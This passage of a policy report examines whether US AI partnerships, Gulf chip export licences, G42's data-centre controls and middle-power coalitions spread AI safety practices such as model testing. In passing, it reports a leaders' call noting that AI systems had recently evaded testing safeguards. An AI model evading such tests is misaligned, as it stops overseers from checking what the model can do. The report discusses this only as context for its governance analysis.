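This is strong evidence that American pressure can delay a digital law, but that law concerns competition between companies. Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026, in the same week as Vance's warning, although trade policy became a significant issue for the officials drafting its detailed rules, according to MLex's *Trump trade policy now big issue for South Korea's AI policy making*. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises exporters to check that they comply before they launch a product. American pressure may still have softened some of the detailed rules.

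Trade agreements can also restrict future safety rules. Many forbid governments from demanding a product's source code as a condition of sale. Japan accepted such a clause in a 2019 agreement with the United States, with an exception for specific investigations. An Oxford policy brief, *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), warns that it is unclear whether these clauses also cover training data and algorithms, and that they could therefore limit audits of AI systems. These clauses matter less for UK AISI's tests, since an evaluator can learn a lot by prompting a model without reading its code.

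Industry groups on both sides of the Atlantic want these rules. In July 2026 CCIA, an American-led trade association, asked for a binding digital agreement with Britain in its *Written Evidence UK trade with the US* (2026), citing the Japanese one as a precedent. techUK, the British industry's trade body, has also called for "comprehensive and binding trade commitments". If Britain signs such an agreement, it will be hard to tell how much American pressure contributed.

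Washington itself relaxed its terms in the Gulf. Just Security notes that the July 2026 rule dropped the security conditions attached to earlier chip shipments, which suggests that a partner with enough money and political goodwill can bargain for looser security as well.

### Crowding out

Partnerships could weaken safety rules even if no official wanted them to. Few civil servants understand frontier AI, and those negotiating over chips, power and land for data centres cannot draft a testing law at the same time. Critics see something similar in Britain. According to a Just Security article on the Technology Prosperity Deal, experts warn that the country's leaders have promoted investment and delayed regulation before working out what AI can do for the public.

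The United States mostly offers its partners help with things other than AI safety. The executive order requires every export package to include security measures, but not tests for dangerous capabilities. In Delhi, Kratsios announced help for national AI companies, new lending programmes, technical volunteers from the Peace Corps, and a project on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Only the standards project deals with how AI systems behave, and industry is to lead it.

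Staff lists and budgets would be the best test of this argument. If a ministry moved its safety experts to data-centre projects, or postponed a consultation because it had nobody to run it, that would support the argument. A ministry that expanded both kinds of work would count against it, and South Korea looks like an example. It opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, brought its AI law into force in January 2026, and finished an action plan with 99 tasks a month later, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. But it had not yet set up a planned AI policy centre, so it may still have been short of staff.

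In Britain, political attention to AI risk has grown alongside the building programme. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that more than 125 lawmakers support a campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, and that the AI minister now attends cabinet. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, wants more investment in British AI as well as guardrails. She complains that Britain is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models", but does not blame Washington for the lack of rules.

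### Was there much to weaken?

Defenders of the partnerships can reply that earlier safety commitments were weak. The companies' 2023 promises were voluntary, and Britain had no testing law to repeal. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, but it was a pledge on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, so their refusal changed little about how anyone tests models. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that Washington signed the Delhi summit's declaration a year later, along with China and the other G7 countries.

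This reply works better against the complaints about names and declarations than against the complaint about the British bill. New norms usually begin as weak promises, and the bill was meant to turn one of them into a legal duty, but ministers delayed it, so the promise stayed voluntary.

A stronger reply is that the United States tightened its own control of frontier models in June 2026 by restricting two Anthropic models. A government that blocks models it considers dangerous has some concern for safety. But it can still oppose foreign laws that bind its companies, so the restrictions do not show that it has stopped discouraging regulation abroad.

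The restrictions help show whether partners are following the American example or protecting their access to American models. Partners following the example should have moved towards stricter control of new models after June, while those protecting their access should have avoided imposing new duties on American developers. Britain has shown signs of both. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm, but days later Reynolds refused to make it a legal duty. He gave the possible loss of American models as a reason, which suggests that British ministers now care more about keeping access than about following Washington's example.

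## The view that middle powers and their technical institutes carry the norms

One group thinks AI safety practices spread mainly among America's partners themselves, through the engineers who test models and through agreements between governments of similar rank. The group includes British ministers, researchers at the think tanks Chatham House and Brookings, and admirers of a speech that Canadian prime minister Mark Carney gave at Davos in January 2026. Supporters and critics of the American partnerships, by contrast, both assume that Washington largely decides which AI practices its partners adopt.

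In *‘The Old Order is Not Coming Back’*, Carney (2026) described a rupture in the world order but insisted that middle powers "aren't powerless". He urged them to build coalitions issue by issue with whoever shared enough common ground. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, has since taken up the idea.

In April the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, applied similar thinking to AI. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) noted that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. She wanted Britain to back its own companies and work with other middle powers on AI security and on standards for how AI is used, so that it would become an indispensable partner without trying to build everything itself. The middle powers she named were France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters'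 *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Kendall denied that any of this would weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. This is easy to believe about testing, because the American institute belongs to the Network that Britain chairs, and leading American developers let UK AISI evaluate their models. Others who share her view want more distance from Washington. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that relying only on closeness to the United States "looks less sensible with every passing day". British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* proposes using Britain's safety expertise and its standing among middle powers as leverage, so that both Washington and the developers have reasons to keep supplying Britain.

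### Testers who outlast governments

Test results are hard to compare without a common method. If one evaluator gives a model one attempt at a hacking task and another gives it ten attempts with better tools, they may reach opposite conclusions. Engineers who have agreed on the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring can check each other's results, and they have reason to keep doing so whatever their ministers think of regulation.

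The institutes have survived changes of government. A Conservative government set up the British one, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. The American one also remained after the change from Biden to Trump. The words "measurement" and "evaluation" in the Network's new title fairly describe what its engineers do. Not every subject has been kept, however, since British ministers removed bias from their institute's remit in 2025.

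Expertise also attracts other governments. In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model could find new weaknesses in software, and confirmed it. Kendall said afterwards that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, and promised that Britain would use the Network's July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models. Other governments would be learning, in the political scientists' sense, if they adopted a British method because they had seen it work.

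*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), takes an example from cybersecurity. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical credibility allowed it to coordinate the response, and experts in government and industry exchanged information informally. Britain then centralised its handling of such attacks. Trusted experts had quickly improved British practice, but little changed internationally because they could not write rules for other countries and no institution had the jurisdiction or procedures to act.

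The technical route also does not reach India and the Gulf states, which are outside the Network. And because the American institute is a member, a practice that Japan adopted through the Network might still come partly from its partnership with the United States.

### What a coalition could pool

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the fullest case that middle powers can set terms together that none could set alone. It argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, talent, industrial data and customers to keep some control over the AI they use. Under its plan for "modular sovereignty", members would share what is too expensive for one country, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, but each would still decide how to apply the results at home.

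The plan relies heavily on public purchasing. Brookings wants member governments to commit a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, and to open their tenders to one another's companies. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work, while the EU's latest tender for giant AI data centres offers up to €10 billion in public money.

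Brookings is mainly worried about dependence and says little about testing models for dangerous abilities. But joint purchasing could spread safety practices too. If hospitals and grid operators in a dozen countries required the same independent test report before buying any model, a developer would have a commercial reason to get one. One country's hospitals would have much less influence. There is some precedent, since Brookings observes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave.

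Middle powers also hold strong positions in the supply chain. American chip companies depend on machines, materials and memory chips from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Brookings advises middle powers against threatening to withhold these supplies, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It hopes mutual dependence will encourage restraint on all sides.

Brookings estimates that a credible programme would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and admits that the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. Governments would cover part of the gap through purchases they had already budgeted for, and members would get access to shared facilities in return for their contributions. The European cloud project Gaia-X shows how such a plan can fail. It had a standards association but little capital, and after years it had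 produced no European competitor to the American cloud companies. Airbus succeeded with binding orders and a single company responsible for delivery.

Chatham House suggests a smaller plan in which Britain would build enough computing capacity to run critical AI services and commit any surplus to start-ups, universities and a technology stack shared with other middle powers. It also wants NATO members to agree on common cloud standards, and Britain's Sovereign AI fund to back open-source projects with European and Commonwealth partners. Kendall put the fund's budget at £500 million, so British taxpayers would pay most of the early cost.

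### Plans for cooperation on safety

A partnership between Britain and Canada would probably be the quickest to set up. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, written by three guest authors for the British defence institute RUSI, proposes one. UK AISI and its Canadian counterparts would test models together, and the two governments would agree on common standards and buy AI systems jointly. They would also fund a defence accelerator, share military test sites and make it easier for specialists to move between the countries. The two treasuries would pay. The paper gives no total cost, but joint testing should save money, according to the paper.

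Most of this plan is meant to get AI into use faster. It argues that this does not conflict with safety, because people will not trust or accept AI that governments deploy carelessly. The two countries also have a small existing project on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, which lends this view some support.

Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic about ordinary diplomacy and want governments to prepare for an AI crisis. They propose emergency channels like the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and teams formed by allied institutes to investigate incidents. Governments would also draft agreements in advance, with "red lines" that trigger action. Negotiators have used ready-made drafts before. An amendment on phasing down certain refrigerant gases was ready years before governments adopted it at Kigali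 in 2016.

Under this plan, governments would fund their institutes' new duties, and developers would build ways to shut their models down. But a crisis can also divide governments. The paper concedes that COVID-19 did, partly because states blamed one another for it.

Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would cost far less, since the host mainly pays for meetings and officials, but it would depend much more on other governments' agreement. The G20 works by consensus, and both the United States and China are members. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to use the presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, and accepts that this would need both superpowers' support. Kratsios's rejection of global AI governance makes that unlikely for now.

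In *The UK and Canada*, Avital Zuk Avina is more hopeful about cooperation without American leadership, citing the pandemic treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted in 2025. Wilkinson and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the treaty, because much of its critical guidance is missing or non-binding. An AI agreement reached without the United States could easily have the same defect.

Some leaders have already begun to coordinate. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Carney to ask him to join a plan for regulating AI, and Carney agreed within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Carney has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms.

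Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published their text in September 2026. The version on Stubb's presidential website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mentions AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States did not join, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026).

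In November, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered leaders and developers for another declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, Japan, Canada and France. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and recognised the Network's role in making test results comparable. Britain and Japan may have hesitated, since neither was among the six governments first listed in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

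### Acting without Washington

Middle powers build few of the models they want to make safer. Chatham House concedes that the frontier models and most of the computing power are still in the United States. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, plans to train its models for robots and industry on about 27,500 American Nvidia chips. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed policy adviser who said at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development.

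The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Another participant, just back from California, reported that people at several frontier developers did not trust the American government to act in good faith and therefore wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". This account is second-hand, and employees do not set company policy.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration, which is better evidence that developers will cooperate. But Stanciuc noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that Google and Meta had not signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak.

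Middle powers also disagree among themselves. France did not sign the September call, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. It also initially opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica. Japan and South Korea have unresolved concerns about trust and technology transfer. Britain hopes to lead, but Breese found that its government has struggled to agree on how far rules should go. India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are absent from the Paris list, although the UAE joined a French declaration on protecting children, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

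Carney's approach can handle some of this, because a coalition for one issue does not need permanent members. Canada joined the September call and France did not, yet both signed the Paris text in November. But Wilkinson and colleagues identify a harder problem, which is that middle powers worry about losing access to frontier technology and are therefore less willing to pursue strict rules. A flexible coalition does not remove that worry, and the American restrictions of June 2026 can only have increased it.

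Brookings itself raises another difficulty, concluding that middle powers default to frameworks convened by Washington when they have not built their own. Japan and South Korea, for example, joined Pax Silica early, although suspicion of the United States was growing. Even Carney reportedly agreed around the time of the June G7 summit that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

Washington may also try to discourage alternatives. The draft American letter reported in August objects to "duplicative initiatives" but does not name China, so officials could apply the phrase to a project among allies. Brookings expects they could also tighten chip licences or cloud contracts, or use security ties to keep countries from joining such a project.

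It recommends that middle powers work inside Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's and build their own capacity alongside it. In November Britain and Japan signed both the American-led San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology and the Paris text on testing models, which was easy because the two texts do not conflict. Members of a coalition would face a harder choice if American officials objected to a shared testing requirement and they had to decide whether to keep it.

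## Do chip licence conditions spread safety or only guard the hardware?

Chip exports to the Gulf are the clearest test of whether partners adopt safety practices along with American technology. For years, Emirati companies needed the US government's permission to buy advanced chips, and Saudi companies still do. Supporters of the deals expect companies with trusted access to adopt good practices too. If they are right, G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, should by now have changed how they test models as well as how they guard data centres.

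### How an export licence works

The exporter, usually the chipmaker or a company that builds servers, applies to BIS, naming the goods, the company that will receive them and the end users who will operate them. The form takes an estimated half an hour to fill in, according to the Federal Register notice on the UAE, but the decision can take many months.

BIS then checks who owns each end user, what it has bought before and whether it trades with forbidden buyers. It also consults other departments, including State and Defense, and an American official may visit the site. BIS can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as a cap on the number of chips, a ban on certain customers or a duty to send regular reports. The exporter has to tell the buyer about any conditions the buyer must meet.

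After delivery, the exporter keeps its records for five years, and BIS can send an inspector to check that the chips are in the right place. A company that breaks the terms risks a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction and may lose access to American goods. People who break them deliberately can go to prison for up to 20 years. G42 probably worries more about being denied a shipment than about a fine, since its data centres run on American chips.

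In principle, BIS could use licence conditions to require safety work. For example, it could release chips only to buyers that test whether each model they train on them could help someone make biological weapons, and that send BIS the results. The conditions officials have described so far don't deal with safety work.

### From the 2023 controls to the first Gulf approvals

The current licence requirement for advanced chips dates from 17 November 2023, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (Wise, 2026). It applied to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, from which American officials feared chips might leak to China.

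G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms that same month. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the company, with the Biden administration's support, and G42 obtained licences for Nvidia chips that year. The two companies also signed a binding assurance agreement worked out with the American and Emirati governments. The companies said it covered responsible AI as well as trade and security rules, but they kept the text private. Of the arrangements behind the Gulf's chips, this agreement is the most likely to contain a safety condition.

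BIS also began approving data centre operators in advance instead of judging every chip shipment. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a voluntary programme that approves operators if they accept rigorous compliance measures.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to build a worldwide system on similar lines. Its AI Diffusion Rule attached security and reporting safeguards to chip exports. It also controlled exports of AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing, according to the entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. This was the closest American export law has come to regulating models. But the rule governed where a model could go, and a developer could have complied without testing the model.

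The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on 13 May 2025, on the eve of the president's Gulf tour. Chip exports to the Gulf still needed licences, because the 2023 requirement remained in force. BIS has since confirmed, as Wise explains, that the requirement also applies to Chinese companies abroad, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by opening a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi.

In October 2025 Washington approved chips for American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle, but not for G42. American operators are easier to police because they answer to American courts even when their servers are abroad. About six weeks later the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements but did not list them.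 The department's Bureau of Industry and Security was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so officials may not have settled every detail.

### What the July 2026 rule kept

BIS sorts countries into groups, which determine the licence exceptions that exporters can use. On 10 July 2026 it removed the UAE from two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles or about chemical and biological weapons, and moved it to Country Group A:5, alongside America's traditional allies. The rule only widens access to licence exceptions, which come with conditions, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). Some press reports nevertheless described military goods, satellites and AI chips as now licence-free for the UAE.

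The recipient and every end user must be on an approved list. It covers the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its cloud business, Core42, can receive chips and servers but not the wider range of military and industrial goods. Other state-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify automatically. BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year.

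Several duties remain under the loosened rules for shipments to the UAE, but none concerns what an AI model can do. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advise exporters to keep screening customers against American blacklists and sanctions and asking how they will use the goods, because a place on the list does not override the bans on dangerous uses and users. Exporters must also keep their records, and those using the main licence exception must file details of each shipment electronically. A company that wants to join the list must show BIS that it can comply and has complied in the past. The commerce secretary then decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

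Just Security warned in July that the rule also removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, because Washington had imposed those limits through licences that G42 no longer needed. The November rule on remote access has since closed much of that gap. Washington loosened its control over how the chips are used and then tightened it within four months, without asking for model testing either time.

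### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

No other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's new status, as Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes. Humain, owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, still needs licences and must meet the security and reporting terms of November 2025. It received at least some Blackwell chips that December, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them.

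In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a plan to install about 27,000 chips, with up to 84 megawatts of capacity, in stages from the end of the year. Larger installations are due from mid-2027, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer that Humain has not named.

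The first 27,000 chips would fit under the ceiling of 35,000 if Humain had used little of it. Later chips would probably need new approvals, which would give BIS another chance to set conditions. This makes Saudi Arabia a better place than the UAE to look for future American influence. Licensing pressure would be a plausible cause if Humain adopted a testing policy shortly before a large approval, but a less plausible one if the policy came only after Saudi Arabia had gained the same status as the UAE.

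### G42's controls, one by one

G42 keeps advanced American chips in its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of guarded data centres with their own rules for staff, customers and equipment. It developed the system with guidance from the US and UAE governments and followed the principles of NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of cybersecurity controls. In February 2026 G42 announced plans to add an "assurance framework" to track the chips and their use. The table combines G42's account with Semafor's October 2025 report on the data centres.

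| Control | Status | What it does | Kind of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked sites and restricted logins | In use | Keeps outsiders away from the servers, in person and over the network | Security |
| Encryption to an American government standard | In use | Makes stolen data unreadable | Security |
| Separation of the servers from cameras and cooling systems | In use | Stops attackers from reaching the servers through weaker equipment | Security |
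| Hardware from Western countries only | In use | Reduces the risk of a hidden Chinese entry point | Security |
| Screening of staff, customers and visitors; no Chinese nationals among the workers | In use | Keeps out people who might steal or divert technology | Security |
| Continuous monitoring and logs | In use | Flags unusual activity, including very large training runs | Security, with a possible safety use |
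| Location checks | Planned | Confirm where the chips are and that G42 controls them | Security |
| A shared "common operating picture" | Planned | Shows where the chips are and whether their use is authorised | Security |
| Export-control safeguards and a channel to regulators | Planned | Helps G42 apply American rules and answer officials' questions | Security |
| Cryptographic tracking of workloads | Planned | Records what runs on the chips and whether G42 has authorised it | Security, with a possible safety use |

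Eight of the ten controls protect only against theft, intrusion and diversion. The other two would give a safety team useful information. G42 wants to track work down to individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. These records might help investigators identify which customer had used a model to write malware, but G42's stated reasons for the tracking are to verify the integrity and origin of the work and to confirm that somebody had authorised it.

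The planned controls are also less certain than some descriptions suggest. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the tracking of every token and workload in the present tense, though it calls the project a pilot. The State Department was more cautious in a statement about a March 2026 meeting. It called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" but said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

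No licence appears to have required the new framework. Combs, in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*, quotes Helberg as telling a House committee that the framework was a pilot "on a voluntary basis". G42 hopes that other countries in Pax Silica will copy it. Supporters of trusted access can fairly count it in their favour that G42 volunteered for more inspection than its licence appears to have required. But G42 also had a commercial reason to volunteer, because it was waiting for the first chips under its November approval and lobbying for easier terms.

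American pressure also does not explain the whole system. Semafor traces G42's work on secure data centres to the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law that can oblige American technology companies to hand over customers' data even when they store it abroad. China has similar laws. The UAE saw both countries' laws as a threat to its control over its data, so it had its own reasons to build secure data centres. The ban on Chinese workers and the measures against diversion are much easier to attribute to Washington.

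### How much computing the conditions covered

The November licences covered a small part of what the UAE plans to build. According to Just Security, 35,000 chips are enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre, or just under 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Humain's plan implies about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. The campus that G42 and its American partners are building in Abu Dhabi is due to reach 5,000 megawatts. G42's 35,000 chips would therefore fill 2 per cent of it, and a full campus would hold about 1.75 million.

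G42's chip allowance would not fill the first stage. The UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* (2026) promised 500 megawatts by the end of 2026, while Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* put the first stage at 250 megawatts. The allowance would cover a fifth of the higher figure or two-fifths of the lower one.

The conditions also applied only briefly to new shipments. The first advanced chips under the agreement reached the UAE in May 2026, and the July rule ended G42's need for individual licences about two months later. Just Security found that only a first batch had reached G42 by then. Even if the November terms required model testing, G42 or American companies will be able to import most of the campus's chips without those terms.

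G42 may still run the later chips under the same security rules. It has already paid for the locks, screening and monitoring, and it will need BIS's goodwill if it has to reapply for the approved list in 2027. Security practices could therefore outlast the licences that encouraged them. There is less reason to expect this of safety practices that no published condition required.

American companies will use most of the computing power. The 2025 framework reportedly allowed the UAE 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which G42 would receive a fifth directly. G42 (2025) says it is building the first large cluster on the campus, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, for OpenAI. Most models on the campus may therefore come from American developers that follow their own safety policies. People in the Gulf may benefit if those policies are good, but no Emirati company or ministry would have adopted a new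 practice.

### Did model testing follow the chips?

Two Abu Dhabi organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (the government research body behind the Falcon models), were among the sixteen original signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments. The commitments are voluntary and call for each company to publish a safety framework (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

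G42's framework, published on 6 February 2025, commits the company to checking for two dangerous abilities throughout a model's life. A model would cross the first threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or help design one much more harmful than existing weapons. The second threshold concerns cyberattacks. If a model crosses either threshold, G42 must strengthen its safeguards. The company says it may later add thresholds for models that act on their own or manipulate people.

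G42's safety policy is serious on paper. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and looks for nine elements, such as conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of G42, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contain all nine. G42's covers fewer dangers than some of these, however. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for instance, also watch for models that could speed up AI research. METR does not vouch for the quality of any company's policy.

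The Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing comparable. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the signatories that had not yet released a framework, along with France's Mistral and several Chinese developers. This matters because the institute publishes the weights of Falcon models for anyone to download, which makes protection against theft useless and leaves tests before release as the last chance to catch a dangerous ability.

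Both organisations were in Abu Dhabi and faced the same American chip controls, but only G42 published a framework. This is weak evidence against the idea that the controls produced it, because G42 wanted far more chips and had more to prove in Washington, so it may have faced stronger American pressure. There is stronger evidence from other countries, since Naver of South Korea and Cohere of Canada also signed at Seoul or soon afterwards and published frameworks, although neither country needs American licences for these chips.

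The timing suggests that the summits prompted G42's framework. G42 published it four days before the Paris summit, the deadline the Seoul signatories had agreed to for publishing such frameworks. This was nine months before the November 2025 licences, so they cannot have caused it, though G42 may have hoped that a good safety record would help it obtain chips.

Microsoft is a more plausible American influence on G42's safety policy. The two companies made an agreement in April 2024, a month before G42 signed the Seoul commitments, and said it covered responsible AI. Microsoft signed the same commitments and published a framework with the same nine elements. If Microsoft's staff helped G42 write its policy, the partnership did spread a safety practice, although the practice came from a company and not from chip licensing. So far, only the dates and the similarity of the policies suggest that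 they helped.

G42's conduct since February 2025 matters more than the text of its framework. When it announced the policy, G42 (2025) said it had set up a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee compliance and risk assessments, and promised independent audits and public transparency. Fast Company Middle East's *G42 unveils frontier AI Safety Framework to strengthen AI governance* also reported on a suite of safety tests and a public leaderboard. Together these form at least the outline of an institution, and the leaderboard would be a small piece of evidence about behaviour.

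G42's later announcement about its chips, in February 2026, describes at length how it will track hardware but does not mention the safety framework, the governance board or tests of models. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* describes an event where Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, spoke about the partnership and stressed export controls, cybersecurity and physical security. Both would have been natural occasions to mention model testing if the people who run the secure data centres had also begun to do it.

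American officials do not seem to have asked for a safety framework either. Apple and Oracle are on the July list, although neither was among the twelve companies with published frameworks in METR's count, so BIS did not require a published framework for unlicensed chips, at least from American companies. In a March 2026 statement, the State Department promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", and the part that Bloomberg Law reported contains nothing about safety. The private terms of the November licences or the Microsoft agreement could still include a safety clause, but nobody who has publicly described either set of terms has mentioned a duty to test models.

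### Investment, war and the approvals

Critics object that even the security conditions mattered less than money and military help, and the timing of G42's approval supports them. When Washington left G42 out of its chip approvals in October 2025, the company's security already met industry standards, and Semafor reported that it had few improvements left to offer. G42 was approved about six weeks later, so it is unlikely that better security changed the decision. Another possible explanation for the delay comes from Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst cited by Semafor, who thought "bandwidth issues" in the administration might be holding up the licences.

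Investment was part of the bargain. The October approvals for American operators came after the UAE agreed to match them with investments in the United States. According to Just Security, the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs G42, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in the Trump and Witkoff families' cryptocurrency venture before the November approvals. The July rule then committed the US government to "favorably review" licence applications involving the Emirati investor MGX. According to a CNBC report, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had used the same venture's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the rule. The order of events does not prove that the money bought the approvals, but it makes it harder for the administration to present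 them as a reward for good security.

The war with Iran seems to have mattered most in the July upgrade. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), opened with two of the rule's reasons: the defence partnership and Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* also presented the upgrade as a reward for Emirati help.

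Military help cannot be the whole explanation, because Israel fought in the same war and did not receive the same status. Security still mattered after the November approvals. American and Emirati officials discussed G42's controls in March 2026, and the first chips arrived in May. G42 probably needed good security to be considered, and investment and political support to be approved.

This weakens the incentive for other companies to copy G42's controls. Humain could adopt every one of them and still wait for chips because Riyadh had offered less help in a war or had fallen out with Washington over something else. It would have even less reason to pay for model tests that American officials had not requested. Licences can spread a practice reliably only if buyers know which practices will earn them chips.

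Congress could make the conditions more predictable. Hancock reports that senior members of both parties renewed their push for chip controls in the annual defence bill after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026. One proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, much as G42 has offered to do. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects Nvidia to pay more attention to compliance and end-use checks in the Gulf. Both changes would better protect chips against diversion without requiring anyone to test a model.

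### The documents that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the conditions attached to the November 2025 licences. US law generally keeps licensing files confidential, but congressional committees can obtain them, and G42 or Humain could ask permission to publish the terms. A clause requiring tests of models trained on the chips would be the first proof that Washington had used a chip licence to spread a safety practice. If the terms covered only security, customers and reporting, they would confirm that the licences were meant to protect the hardware.

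The text of the 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 could change the account of where G42's safety framework came from, because it would show whether "responsible AI" meant a specific duty, such as testing for biological risks, or only general principles. Drafts of the framework and correspondence with Microsoft would also help, especially if they showed who proposed the thresholds and the power to halt development.

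If G42 applies to stay on the approved list in 2027, its application and BIS's reply will be another important record. The application should describe the company's compliance since July 2026, including whether it put its newer chips under the same controls as the licensed ones. BIS's reply would show whether officials now ask about the models that G42 trains.

Only G42 can supply the best evidence about its own behaviour. An independent audit would need to cover a named model, the tests run on it, their results, and whether the governance board changed or delayed its release. Staff records could then show whether the testers came from the teams G42 built to meet its licence conditions. For the Technology Innovation Institute, a test report dated before the release of a new Falcon model would be a good start.

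## Does joint testing by AI safety institutes change what members do?

None of the known conditions on US chip sales to the Gulf requires buyers to test their AI models. Joint testing by AI safety institutes is a more likely way for model testing to spread. Ten governments have cooperated on joint testing through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes since November 2024.

### How an institute tests a model

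An institute needs access to a model before it can test it. It can download a model whose developer has published the weights, but for an unreleased model it has to reach an agreement with the developer. UK AISI cannot force developers to agree, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its access has been under threat.

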